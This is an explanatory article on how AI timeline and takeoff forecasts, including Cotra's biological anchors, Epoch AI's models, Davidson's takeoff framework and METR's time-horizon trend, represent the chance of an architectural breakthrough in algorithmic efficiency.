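# How AI timeline and takeoff models represent the chance of an architectural breakthrough

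## How compute-based forecasts work and where a breakthrough would enter

A timeline model gives probabilities for the year in which artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated capability, such as doing most paid intellectual work as well as people do. A takeoff model describes how fast AI improves once it does much of the AI research itself. Both turn assumptions about money, computer chips and research into dates, and people who plan for advanced AI read them mainly to learn how long they have. Safety researchers care most about lead time, the time between a usable warning and the arrival of the capability that safety measures must be ready for.

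Many of the most detailed forecasting models use computing power, or "compute", as their main quantity. Other methods include surveying experts, running prediction markets and extending the trend line of a benchmark. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, credits compute-based models with resting on measurable quantities and forcing their builders to state assumptions openly. It also finds the models extremely sensitive to their inputs. In one well-known case, a modest change to an estimate of biological efficiency can move the forecast by decades.

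AI progress depends on more than the amount of compute, because researchers keep finding better ways to use it. Most of these improvements are small, but occasionally one is very large. A forecaster has to treat the next large one in some way, even if that means leaving it out of the forecast.

### Physical compute, effective compute and the requirement

Physical compute is the number of arithmetic steps that go into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer's supply depends on how much money it spends and how many FLOP each dollar buys. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that FLOP per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year and investment by a factor of about 2.5. Multiplying these gives 3.75, close to the fourfold yearly growth of the largest training runs over the past decade. Forecasters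 like compute partly because such steady growth is easy to extend into the future.

Another reason is that capability seems to rise with compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, checked this with two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes built with the same methods. They measured capability by time horizon, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time, and estimated it mostly from benchmark scores. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line across a 10,000-fold range, flattening a little at the top. A single slope fitted both families well. Two families are thin evidence, and Whitfill and his coauthors do not call it decisive.

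Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets the same computing power produce a more capable model. Researchers measure it by how much compute a new method saves. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) defines one algorithm as twice as good as another if it achieves the same benchmark result with half the compute. The factor by which compute would have to rise for the old method to match the new one is usually called the compute-equivalent gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson and colleagues, 2023) estimates this gain from published results by finding a small model with the new technique that beats a larger model without it, then dividing the larger model's training compute by the smaller one's. Because the small model performs better, the true gain is at least that ratio.

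Effective compute combines the two. It is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a fixed reference date or method:

E(t) = C(t) × A(t)

Effective compute in year t, E(t), is physical compute C(t) multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A(t), which equals 1 at the reference date. If algorithms improve tenfold between 2020 and 2025, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten FLOP of 2020. The requirement R is the effective compute a developer would need to train a model with the stated capability. Developers could train such a model once E(t) passes R. Most compute-based timeline models build on this comparison. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, wrote its 2023 model in almost exactly this form, as A × I × F > T, where I is investment, F is FLOP per dollar and T is the requirement.

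R is the weakest part of these forecasts. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model bases its estimate of R on biology, chiefly the human brain. Epoch AI derived R from the amount of text a judge would have to read before telling a model's writing from an expert's. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, works backward to R from current trends in how much AI speeds up programmers, how much revenue the leading AI company earns, and how long a task its models can finish.

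Because these quantities run to dozens of digits, forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. To multiply two quantities, they add the orders of magnitude. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, compare OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-4. Physical training compute rose about 10,000-fold between them, or four orders of magnitude. Training methods also improved threefold a year for four years, which adds a factor of about 80, or 1.9 orders of magnitude. Effective compute therefore grew by 5.9 orders of magnitude, or roughly 800,000-fold.

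An example with invented numbers shows how these forecasts produce a date. Suppose the largest training run today uses 10²⁷ FLOP, and some capability would take 10³³ FLOP with today's algorithms. The gap is six orders of magnitude. If physical compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year (about a factor of four) and algorithmic efficiency by 0.4 (about a factor of 2.5), effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, and the capability arrives in six years. Without algorithmic progress, it would take ten years.

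A takeoff model uses the same quantities but makes A depend on research effort, including effort by AI. Its results then depend heavily on the returns parameter r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is above 1, fully automated research accelerates itself. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, used a value of about 1.25, derived from admittedly shaky data. His best guess was that AI that could do all cognitive tasks would need four orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI that could readily do 20 percent of them. At half an order of magnitude a year, takeoff would last eight years. A fuller simulation, in which AI gradually takes over the research, gave about five years.

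### What counts as an architectural breakthrough

A neural network's architecture specifies which computations it performs and how its parts connect. An architectural breakthrough is a new design that yields a far larger gain than a typical year of algorithmic progress, or that reaches capabilities the old design could not. The usual example is the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which underlies modern language models. Its predecessors, such as the LSTM (long short-term memory network), processed text one word at a time. A transformer processes a whole passage at once during training and learns which words are relevant to each other. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that switching to the transformer gave a 352-fold gain at 2023 levels of compute.

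The equation can represent a large efficiency gain. A design that needs a hundredth of the compute raises A by two orders of magnitude, and if it appeared tomorrow in the invented example, the capability would arrive in four years instead of six. The gain may also be scale-dependent, meaning that its size changes with the amount of compute used. A method's scaling exponent measures how fast its error falls as its training compute grows, so a design with a better exponent gains a larger advantage as training runs get bigger. A is then harder to track, but it still has a value at each level of compute.

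A compute-equivalent gain cannot represent a design that does what the old one could not do at any scale. If the old design's score on some task levels off at 60 percent however large the training run, and a new design scores 90 percent, no multiple of the old compute matches the new result, so there is no gain to enter into A. With the old design as the reference, R is infinite and the forecast date never arrives.

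Davidson's Open Philanthropy report assumes that some amount of compute, perhaps an enormous one, would have been enough to train human-level AI with 2020 algorithms, and that better software only lowers that amount. Under this assumption, human-level AI does not require a breakthrough. Sarma and colleagues, however, cite Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, who holds that models trained to produce text piece by piece are fundamentally incapable of human-level intelligence because they lack an internal model of the world and the capacity to plan. Genewein and colleagues write that a paradigm shift might bring a leap in data or energy efficiency, or might overcome theoretical limits on what current architectures can compute. They distinguish such shifts from "evolutions" of the present paradigm, such as longer memory and learning after deployment, which large research communities are already working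 on.

If an old design would need a million times the world's supply of chips to match a new one, nobody can test whether matching it is impossible or just hopelessly inefficient. A forecaster still has to choose, because the forecast gives a late date if the old design is only inefficient and no date if matching the new one is impossible.

### Four places to put a breakthrough

A breakthrough is least visible in these forecasts when it is included in a steady rate of A. Ho and colleagues fitted a constant exponential trend to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months. The transformer appeared in the middle of that period, so the fit spreads its gain evenly over the years before and after it. Anyone who extends such a trend assumes, usually without saying so, that advances of that size will keep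 coming about as often as before. In the invented example, suppose the 0.4 orders of magnitude a year are an average over ten years, and that one new architecture supplied two of the total four. Without another like it, the rate is 0.2, and the capability takes seven and a half years instead of six.

Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that new paradigms have tended to let scaling continue after an old one stopped turning compute into results efficiently. On that view, a breakthrough keeps progress on the trend line, so a forecaster who extends the line has already counted it. This requires replacements to be ready when the old design stalls, because a long search would interrupt the trend. Alexander expects that they will be ready, since laboratories already have many proposals to try.

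Other modelers represent the uncertainty with a multiplier on the rate. Epoch AI started from the measured pace of progress in computer vision and multiplied it by an uncertain factor, since progress toward transformative AI might be faster or slower. Its published settings imply a median of about 0.66 for that factor, with 80% of draws between roughly 0.36 and 1.24. Each simulation draws one base rate and one multiplier and applies them every year until A nears a ceiling, which is also drawn at random. Epoch AI meant the multiplier to cover differences between fields, but a modeler could widen its distribution to allow for breakthroughs. A high draw would then represent a world in which algorithms improve quickly every year from the start, so no simulation would include a decade of slow progress followed by one enormous gain.

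To get that history, a modeler has to add random jumps in A, which are sudden multiplications of algorithmic efficiency. The modeler needs an arrival rate, meaning the expected number of breakthroughs per year, and a distribution of sizes, perhaps one with a fat tail, in which very large values are rare but not negligible. Few forecasters do this. Alexander's essay in Astral Codex Ten roughly estimates the timing using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted some number of years will probably last about as long again. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so he expects the next advance of that size in about nine more. In its usual form, the rule puts the chance of waiting more than s further years at 9/(9 + s), which gives his other figure, a 25 percent chance within three years.

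Last, a forecaster can leave breakthroughs out of the model and add some probability for them afterward. Davidson did this for Open Philanthropy. His simulations assume that capabilities improve continuously with research. Separately, he assigned a probability of about 6 percent to a substantial discontinuity around the human level, meaning a single jump worth more than ten years of progress at earlier rates. He also added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly to account for such a jump. He presents both figures as adjustments made by eye. Genewein and colleagues give no figure because they consider true paradigm shifts nearly impossible to predict.

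Leftover probability makes the forecaster's ignorance explicit, but it is hard to update. If new evidence showed that large advances come twice as often as people thought, nothing in the model would show how far to move the 6 percent. Corrections from outside a model can also favor later dates. In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, one forecaster cut the model's 70 percent chance of automated coding by January 2030 to 60 percent, partly to account for unknown unknowns.

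### Uncertain parameters and random processes

These representations mix two kinds of uncertainty that are easy to confuse. If a trick coin has either two heads or two tails, with no way to tell which before tossing it, the chance of heads on the first toss is one half, just as with a fair coin. Over ten tosses, however, the trick coin gives ten heads or none, while the fair coin usually gives four, five or six. The trick coin's first toss also reveals every later result, which a fair coin's first toss does nothing to predict.

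Uncertainty about the trick coin is parameter uncertainty, because the forecaster does not know a fixed fact about the coin. The fair coin has process randomness, which remains even when the forecaster knows every such fact.

The invented example can include either an uncertain rate of progress or random jumps. Suppose two forecasters both expect algorithms to improve by an average of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. The first thinks the true rate is either 0.2 or 0.6, with equal chances, and never changes. The capability then arrives in seven and a half years at the lower rate or five at the higher. The second is sure of a steady 0.2 but adds jumps of two orders of magnitude that occur at random, once a decade on average. Under this second forecast, there is a 47 percent chance that no jump occurs soon enough to bring the arrival forward from seven and a half years, and a 39 percent chance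 that one occurs early enough for the capability to arrive within five.

The two forecasts look similar at first, but they diverge after two years of slow progress and no jump. The first forecaster has learned that the rate is 0.2 and rules out the five-year date. The second has learned nothing about the future and still gives a jump a chance of just under 10 percent in each coming year. The second must also allow for the capability arriving suddenly, which the first does not. If the jump comes in the sixth or seventh year, the capability arrives with it, even though effective compute may have been a factor of ten or more below the requirement the day before.

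The probabilities that Epoch AI published express uncertainty about quantities that are fixed but unknown. Each simulation starts from a different draw of those quantities, and the probability for a given year is the share of simulations in which effective compute has passed the requirement by then. The default settings gave a median of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2084. This very wide spread comes from the different draws, not from breakthroughs arriving at random times. Davidson's 10,000 simulations for Open Philanthropy also vary the parameters from run to run, while progress within each run stays continuous.

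A forecaster can combine the two by treating the arrival rate of jumps as unknown. Each year without a jump then makes a high arrival rate somewhat less likely, but this evidence builds slowly. If breakthroughs come once a decade on average, five years without one is still more likely than not.

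## Biological anchors and the steady rate of algorithmic progress

Ajeya Cotra's forecast of transformative AI (TAI) for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), did more than any other to establish the compute-based method. Cotra asked when a developer could first afford to train a "transformative model", meaning an AI system whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much compute a training run would take with 2020 algorithms, and then when better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets would make the training affordable. She wrote that, of the model's four main components, she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress.

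### The requirement with 2020 algorithms

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology. She estimated that the human brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Human-made machines tend to be less efficient than natural ones, and after weighing several comparisons she guessed that a network of 2020 design would need ten times as much compute. That is 10¹⁶ FLOP for each "subjective second", the time the network takes to process what a person processes in a second. A typical network using that much compute would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

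The training compute is then a product:

training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the FLOP per subjective second. N is the number of training examples, which rises a little more slowly than the number of parameters. H is the horizon, the number of subjective seconds before it is clear whether a change to the network helped. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that learns to carry out long projects might get none for months. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and split it into a short range (up to about 17 minutes), a medium range (up to 12 days) and a long range (up to 32 years). Her median estimates give roughly 10³⁰ FLOP per subjective second of horizon.

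Cotra added three anchors that are calculated differently. The lifetime anchor takes a brain's computation from birth to age 32, about 10²⁴ FLOP, and multiplies it by about a thousand because machines learn much less efficiently than children. The evolution anchor covers all the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons. For this, Cotra assumed 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each with the nervous system of a small worm, for 10¹⁶ seconds. The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized F but limits the number of parameters to the number of bytes in the human genome, about 750 million.

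Cotra weighted each anchor by her probability that it gives roughly the right requirement. Each anchor also has its own rate of algorithmic progress and its own limit on how far algorithms can improve by 2100.

| Anchor | Weight | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Requirement halves every | Total room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 2 orders of magnitude |
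| Short horizon | 20% | 10³¹ | 3 years | 2 |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 3 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 3 |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 4 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 5 |
| None of these is enough | 10% | – | – | – |

In the podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), Cotra said her estimate of the requirement spans about 22 orders of magnitude. She thought the error from anything the model left out was probably smaller than that. A breakthrough worth a factor of 100 looks minor against that range.

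### When developers can afford it

Cotra assumed that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles about every two years until it reaches 1 percent of the gross domestic product (GDP) of the world's largest economy. Combining these assumptions with the table gives a probability for each year. Epoch AI's summary of the results lists about 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100, with a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

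The medium-horizon anchor shows how much of this rests on algorithms. A dollar buys about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and after eight halvings of the price it buys 10²⁰ in 2045. One percent of US GDP is by then about $440 billion, so the largest affordable training run is 4.5 × 10³¹ FLOP. The requirement started at 3 × 10³⁴, but a thousandfold improvement in algorithms, the most Cotra allows for this anchor, brings it down to 3 × 10³¹. Developers can just afford it. With no algorithmic progress at all, they would have to wait until about 2066. (Her actual curves bend gradually toward their limits, so these dates are approximate.)

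Cotra took the rate mainly from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained six leading image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 and recorded how much compute each took to match AlexNet, the best network of 2012. The 2019 network, EfficientNet-B0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, which means the compute required halved about every 16 months. Cotra also looked at commercial software for solving optimization problems, where running time had halved every 13 months for two decades. Her third comparison was a 2013 survey of six fields, for which she relied on an adviser's reading that halving times ranged from 13 to 36 months.

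Cotra then assumed slower progress for a transformative model, lengthening the time it takes compute requirements to halve from 16 months to between 24 and 42 months. Large groups of researchers had worked directly on the image benchmark, but nobody could work directly on reducing the compute needed to train a model that did not yet exist. Progress would have to come from work on other problems, and it might require simultaneous advances in vision, language and movement. Cotra said there was "massive room for judgment" in this step and that some readers would prefer to adjust the other way.

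AlexNet and EfficientNet are both convolutional networks, a family of designs suited to images. The 44-fold gain therefore came from refining one kind of architecture, and the measurement leaves out any gain from switching to another. In Ho and colleagues' trend for language models, which spans the arrival of the transformer, the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about twice as fast.

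The limits on algorithmic progress in the last column matter as much as its rate. At full speed, progress would reach Cotra's limits in 20 to 33 years. A new advance as large as the transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 352-fold, would by itself exceed the limits for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors and use up most of the room for the medium-horizon anchor.

A Forecasting Research Institute exercise suggests how strong these limits are. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar ran Cotra's model with predictions from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The tournament's superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, expected the compute needed for the image benchmark to halve every 1.6 years. Slowing that rate to allow for harder tasks, as Cotra had done, made no significant difference to the output, probably because algorithms reach the limits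 well before most of the anchors become affordable. The median moved to about 2090 because the superforecasters expected spending to grow more slowly and the price of compute to fall more slowly.

### What the model does with a breakthrough

Cotra distinguished the incremental progress in the table from "breakthrough" progress, which would take a transformative model from impossible, or astronomically expensive, to broadly feasible. In her timeline model, breakthroughs affect only the last row, the 10 percent chance that none of the anchors is enough.

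That row covers the possibility that training a network of 2020 design would take more compute than evolution used, or that the standard training method would never find a workable network at any scale. Cotra thought both were unlikely because evolution was a wasteful search, and AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II, was trained with less computation than evolution performed in a single second. She could imagine someone defending 25 percent for this row, but not 50.

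Cotra's text and spreadsheet treat the probability that no anchor is enough slightly differently. She writes that if the 2020 requirement is above the evolution anchor, she assumes no transformative AI this century. The spreadsheet has separate entries for this probability in 2025 and 2100, and her best guess falls from 10 percent to 3 percent. The seven points go to the other anchors, as though researchers had found a method that brought the requirement within their range.

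If the original 10 percent is right, this amounts to a breakthrough chance of about 1.6 percent a year. It has little effect on the forecast, since holding the row at 10 percent throughout would lower the 2100 probability from 78 percent to about 72 percent and the 2050 probability by about one point. The spreadsheet does not represent a breakthrough that cuts the compute needed for an already feasible route by a factor of a hundred, which is the kind a safety planner would most want to know about.

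The weights on the anchors that require less compute implicitly include the chance of some further breakthroughs. Taken literally, the genome anchor requires an architecture with about a million times fewer parameters, relative to its computing, than existing networks. Cotra doubted that researchers could design one quickly, and kept the 10 percent weight mostly because the genome might still indicate how much long-horizon training an ordinary network needs. The lifetime anchor would be right if, within a few years, someone found a way to learn from far less data. But the relative weights of the anchors are fixed, so the model represents only uncertainty about whether such a design was already within reach in 2020, not the chance that it comes within reach later.

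Cotra handled the remaining possibilities outside the model. She expected the model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the near term, when data, testing or regulation might hold developers back even if they had the compute. She expected it to understate the chance by about 2075, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different route by then. She judged that the two errors roughly cancel near the median. Her published median therefore includes some allowance for new paradigms, but nobody can tell how large that allowance is, or change it without redoing her judgment.

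### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety research, rejected the whole method in his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 account of the dispute, sets out both sides. Yudkowsky's main complaint is that different methods use computing power differently. If the first AGI comes as late as 2040, he argues, its builders will be using a method that nobody knew in 2020, rather than training a brain-sized network of 2020 design somewhat more efficiently. Cotra's figures for parameters, examples and horizons may not describe that method at all. Alexander compares this to building an airplane, which was impossible in 1900 and possible in 1920 for reasons that no efficiency trend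 would have captured.

Cotra's model includes a term for better algorithms, which can represent a gain of any size as long as the old method could do the same job with enough compute. But seven years of data on image recognition don't indicate whether the next gain will be twofold or a millionfold, so the model has no basis for predicting a new paradigm, although it can account for one after it appears.

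In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that critics had misunderstood the forecast's purpose. He treats it as a soft upper limit on how long transformative AI will take. Training an enormous network by brute force is one route. If someone finds a cheaper route first, transformative AI will arrive sooner, so leaving breakthroughs out can only make the forecast too late. Karnofsky also doubted that a new paradigm was close. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had produced most of AI's advances for nearly a decade, and he thought earlier paradigms had come and gone more quickly because they were achieving less.

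The bounding argument works only if brute force would eventually succeed, which Yudkowsky denied. He suspected that the GPT architecture, scaled up and trained in the usual way, would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level one might expect of a GPT-4. If he was right, a breakthrough would be necessary, and the date would have no upper limit until somebody made one. Cotra gives this possibility 10 percent in her last row, so the limit is a soft one.

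Even a sound upper limit is of little use for planning safety work, because it gives roughly the latest date transformative AI could arrive, and planners need to know the earliest. It is also hard to disprove, because any arrival before the 2050s is consistent with it. Cotra herself read her figures as a rough central estimate rather than an upper limit.

### How the forecast turned out

Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, and by early 2026 many forecasters thought even that was too late. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander looked for the mistake using a 2025 report card by John Crox, which compared the growth rates behind Cotra's forecast and Davidson's later takeoff model with Epoch AI's estimates of actual growth. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew about 10.7-fold, with physical compute contributing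 a factor of 3.6 and algorithms a factor of 3.0.

Both forecasts put the contribution from algorithms at a factor of only about 1.3. This underestimate accounts for roughly three-quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from physical compute, partly because developers lengthened their training runs, which neither forecast included.

An error of this kind compounds. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so the medium-horizon anchor was 11.5 orders of magnitude away. Developers would cover that distance in 21 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, but in 11 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, the resulting date for AGI was 2030.

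Alexander concludes that Cotra misjudged the rate of algorithmic progress rather than missing a sudden jump. He finds only two sharp changes in the trends. Training runs began growing faster around 2010, which Cotra already knew. Time horizons began lengthening faster around 2024, when developers let models reason at length before answering. Alexander considers the second change important, but too small to explain the error and not the paradigm shift Yudkowsky had in mind. The laws relating compute to performance have mostly held.

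This evidence is fairly strong, because no new architecture displaced the transformer in those years and algorithms still improved more than twice as fast as Cotra had assumed. At threefold a year, algorithms would improve a thousandfold in little more than six years, which is all the progress the medium-horizon anchor allowed until 2100. However, threefold a year is close to Ho and colleagues' trend, which averages in any jump from the transformer, so some of what Cotra missed may be an old breakthrough that her image-recognition data did not contain.

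Alexander's own explanation concerns the benchmark. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can be ten times slower on easy tasks than on hard ones, because researchers have already made most of the available gains on the easy ones. The benchmark task, matching a 2012 image classifier, was easy by 2019. Cotra had reasoned that a narrow benchmark would exaggerate progress, so she lowered her rate when she should have raised it. A target fixed at 2012 levels would also miss gains that depend on scale.

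Yudkowsky's record is mixed. Models descended from GPT-3 have improved far past the point where he expected them to level off, but developers have changed the training so much that his prediction about the exact GPT recipe remains untested. He also argued that timelines should be shorter than Cotra's because either deep learning would succeed quickly or someone would invent a replacement before the 2050s. Alexander gives him credit for that argument, even though only the first possibility has come true so far. A forecaster who accepted it would have correctly moved the date earlier without knowing anything about the next paradigm.

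### From a single rate to a range

Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the evaluation group Apollo Research, identified part of the problem in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). He expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress, rather than distributions that change over time.

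Because the rate is fixed for each anchor, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the requirement, and an early date is possible only if the requirement is low. A range of rates would also have allowed early dates through fast algorithmic progress, and it would have shown Cotra how much her answer depended on the input she had studied least. Her model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now treat as central. A range alone would not match Hobbhahn's phrase "change over time," though, because the rate would also have to vary within each simulation.

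Epoch AI's 2023 *Direct Approach Interactive Model* makes the first of these changes but not the second. It has the same parts as Cotra's model, and Epoch AI describes it as most similar to hers. Its multiplier on the pace of progress in computer vision serves the same purpose as Cotra's shading. Her change from 16 months to between 24 and 42 months multiplies the rate by 0.38 to 0.67. Epoch AI's median multiplier of 0.66 is near the top of that range, but in some of its simulations algorithms improve faster than they did in vision.

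Epoch AI also started from a faster pace, having estimated in late 2022 that compute needs in computer vision were halving every nine months. Applied to that estimate, the median multiplier gives a halving time of about 14 months, and the middle 80 percent of multipliers give 7 to 25 months. The threefold yearly growth in Crox's comparison is equivalent to halving every seven and a half months, which is just inside the fast end of that range and much faster than Cotra's values of two years or more.

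A new architecture would cause a different problem for this model because it could change the requirement itself. *Direct Approach* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) derives the requirement from scaling laws, the measured relationship between a network's training compute and its errors, and assumes that these laws continue to hold over many more orders of magnitude. The laws describe the networks of the early 2020s. If a new design followed a different law, Epoch AI would have to recalculate the requirement, but its simulations only change how fast developers approach the old one.

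## Forecasts that extrapolate capability trends directly

A forecaster can measure what successive AI models can do, plot the results against the models' release dates, and extend the line, without estimating a compute requirement. The slope reflects everything developers did to improve their models, from larger training runs to better algorithms and data. Because the forecast has no separate term for algorithms, it can represent a breakthrough only as a shift in the line or a change in its slope.

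### Fitting the time-horizon trend

The most prominent line of this kind comes from METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. An AI model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the chance of success, p, on a task of length t:

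p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, where p is one half. METR then takes the models that led the field when they came out, plots the logarithm of h against release date, and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

In January, METR (2026) enlarged the task set to 228 and re-estimated the trend. The horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

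A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. A public model would reach a one-month horizon around September 2027 at the current pace, or in April 2028 at the average pace of 2019 to 2025.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and estimated the human times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, although a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time.

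### How a breakthrough would appear

Suppose the horizon is doubling every six months when a new architecture makes training a hundred times more efficient. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the horizon grows with effective compute raised to the power 0.45, so this gain would multiply it by about eight, or three doublings. If later models keep that lead and improve at the old pace, the trend line steps up and keeps its slope. If progress stalls until the old trend reaches the new model's level, the new model is an outlier with a large residual (its distance from the fitted line). A new design might also speed up later improvement without an initial jump, which would make the line steeper.

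| What the new design does | Time to a target 6 doublings away | Time to a target 12 doublings away |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (old trend continues) | 3 years | 6 years |
| Step of three doublings | 1.5 years | 4.5 years |
| Doubling time falls to three months | 1.5 years | 3 years |
| Outlier, then back to the old line | 3 years | 6 years |

The first model released after a leap in capability appears as a single point above the trend line. Forecasters need several more models to tell whether that point is an outlier or part of a lasting jump, and whether the slope has also changed.

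A forecaster who fits a single line through a one-time jump in capability will mistake the jump for faster growth. For example, if models released at even intervals over six years improve by two doublings a year, with an extra jump of three doublings halfway through, the best-fitting line rises by 2.75 doublings a year, even though the rate was two both before and after the jump.

### What the error band leaves out

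The error band around an extrapolated trend line usually combines uncertainty about the slope with the scatter of past data points. An event that never happened during the period the data cover affects neither, so the band would be just as wide if a new architecture had a 10 percent chance of arriving each year as if it had no chance.

METR's record begins in February 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, and no known architecture has replaced the transformer since. This is weak evidence against breakthroughs, because gaps this long would be common even if breakthroughs came once a decade on average. Adding more transformers to the plot narrows the uncertainty band around the trend but doesn't make a new architecture less likely.

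METR's own interval for the 196-day doubling time was 162 to 223 days. METR calculated it by resampling tasks and test runs, so it shows only how much the estimate might change with different tasks. Kinniment and colleagues report a doubling time of 110 days, which is well outside that interval. The interval was still valid as a description of average progress up to 2025, but anyone who used it as a range for future progress would have been badly overconfident.

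The band can also be too optimistic. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) models the horizon as a product of base capability and reasoning ability, each of which follows an S-curve that climbs and then levels off. The product of several S-curves with staggered starts can look exponential for years, then flatten once the last curve levels off. On this reading, extending METR's line means predicting that new breakthroughs will keep arriving in time to sustain exponential growth.

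Later measurements contradicted the single S-curve that Ge and colleagues fit to the data. The curve grew fastest in June 2025, when the best horizons were a little under two hours. Such a curve levels off at twice its value at the midpoint, which implies a ceiling of about four hours. Within a month of the February preprint, METR had measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. But Ge and colleagues meant only to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and their point about needing further breakthroughs doesn't depend on the fit.

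### The bend of 2024

The record includes one large change of method, the arrival of reasoning models, which began when OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering, so they use more computation at answering time. Developers train them heavily with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for correct results. Reasoning models did not replace the transformer, but they show how a major advance affects a trend forecast.

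In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) looked for a change in the rate of progress by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They fitted a trend with one breakpoint, which fell in April 2024, when progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A forecaster who extended the old trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's models. The breakpoint comes five months before o1-preview, perhaps because the two fitted lines have to meet. If the real change included a jump, the steeper line would have to start before the jump to reach the higher level.

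Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four measures of AI capability. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. On ECI, time horizon and a mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the acceleration is more certain than its exact shape.

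The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools, a setting developers have not focused on in RL training. However, it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

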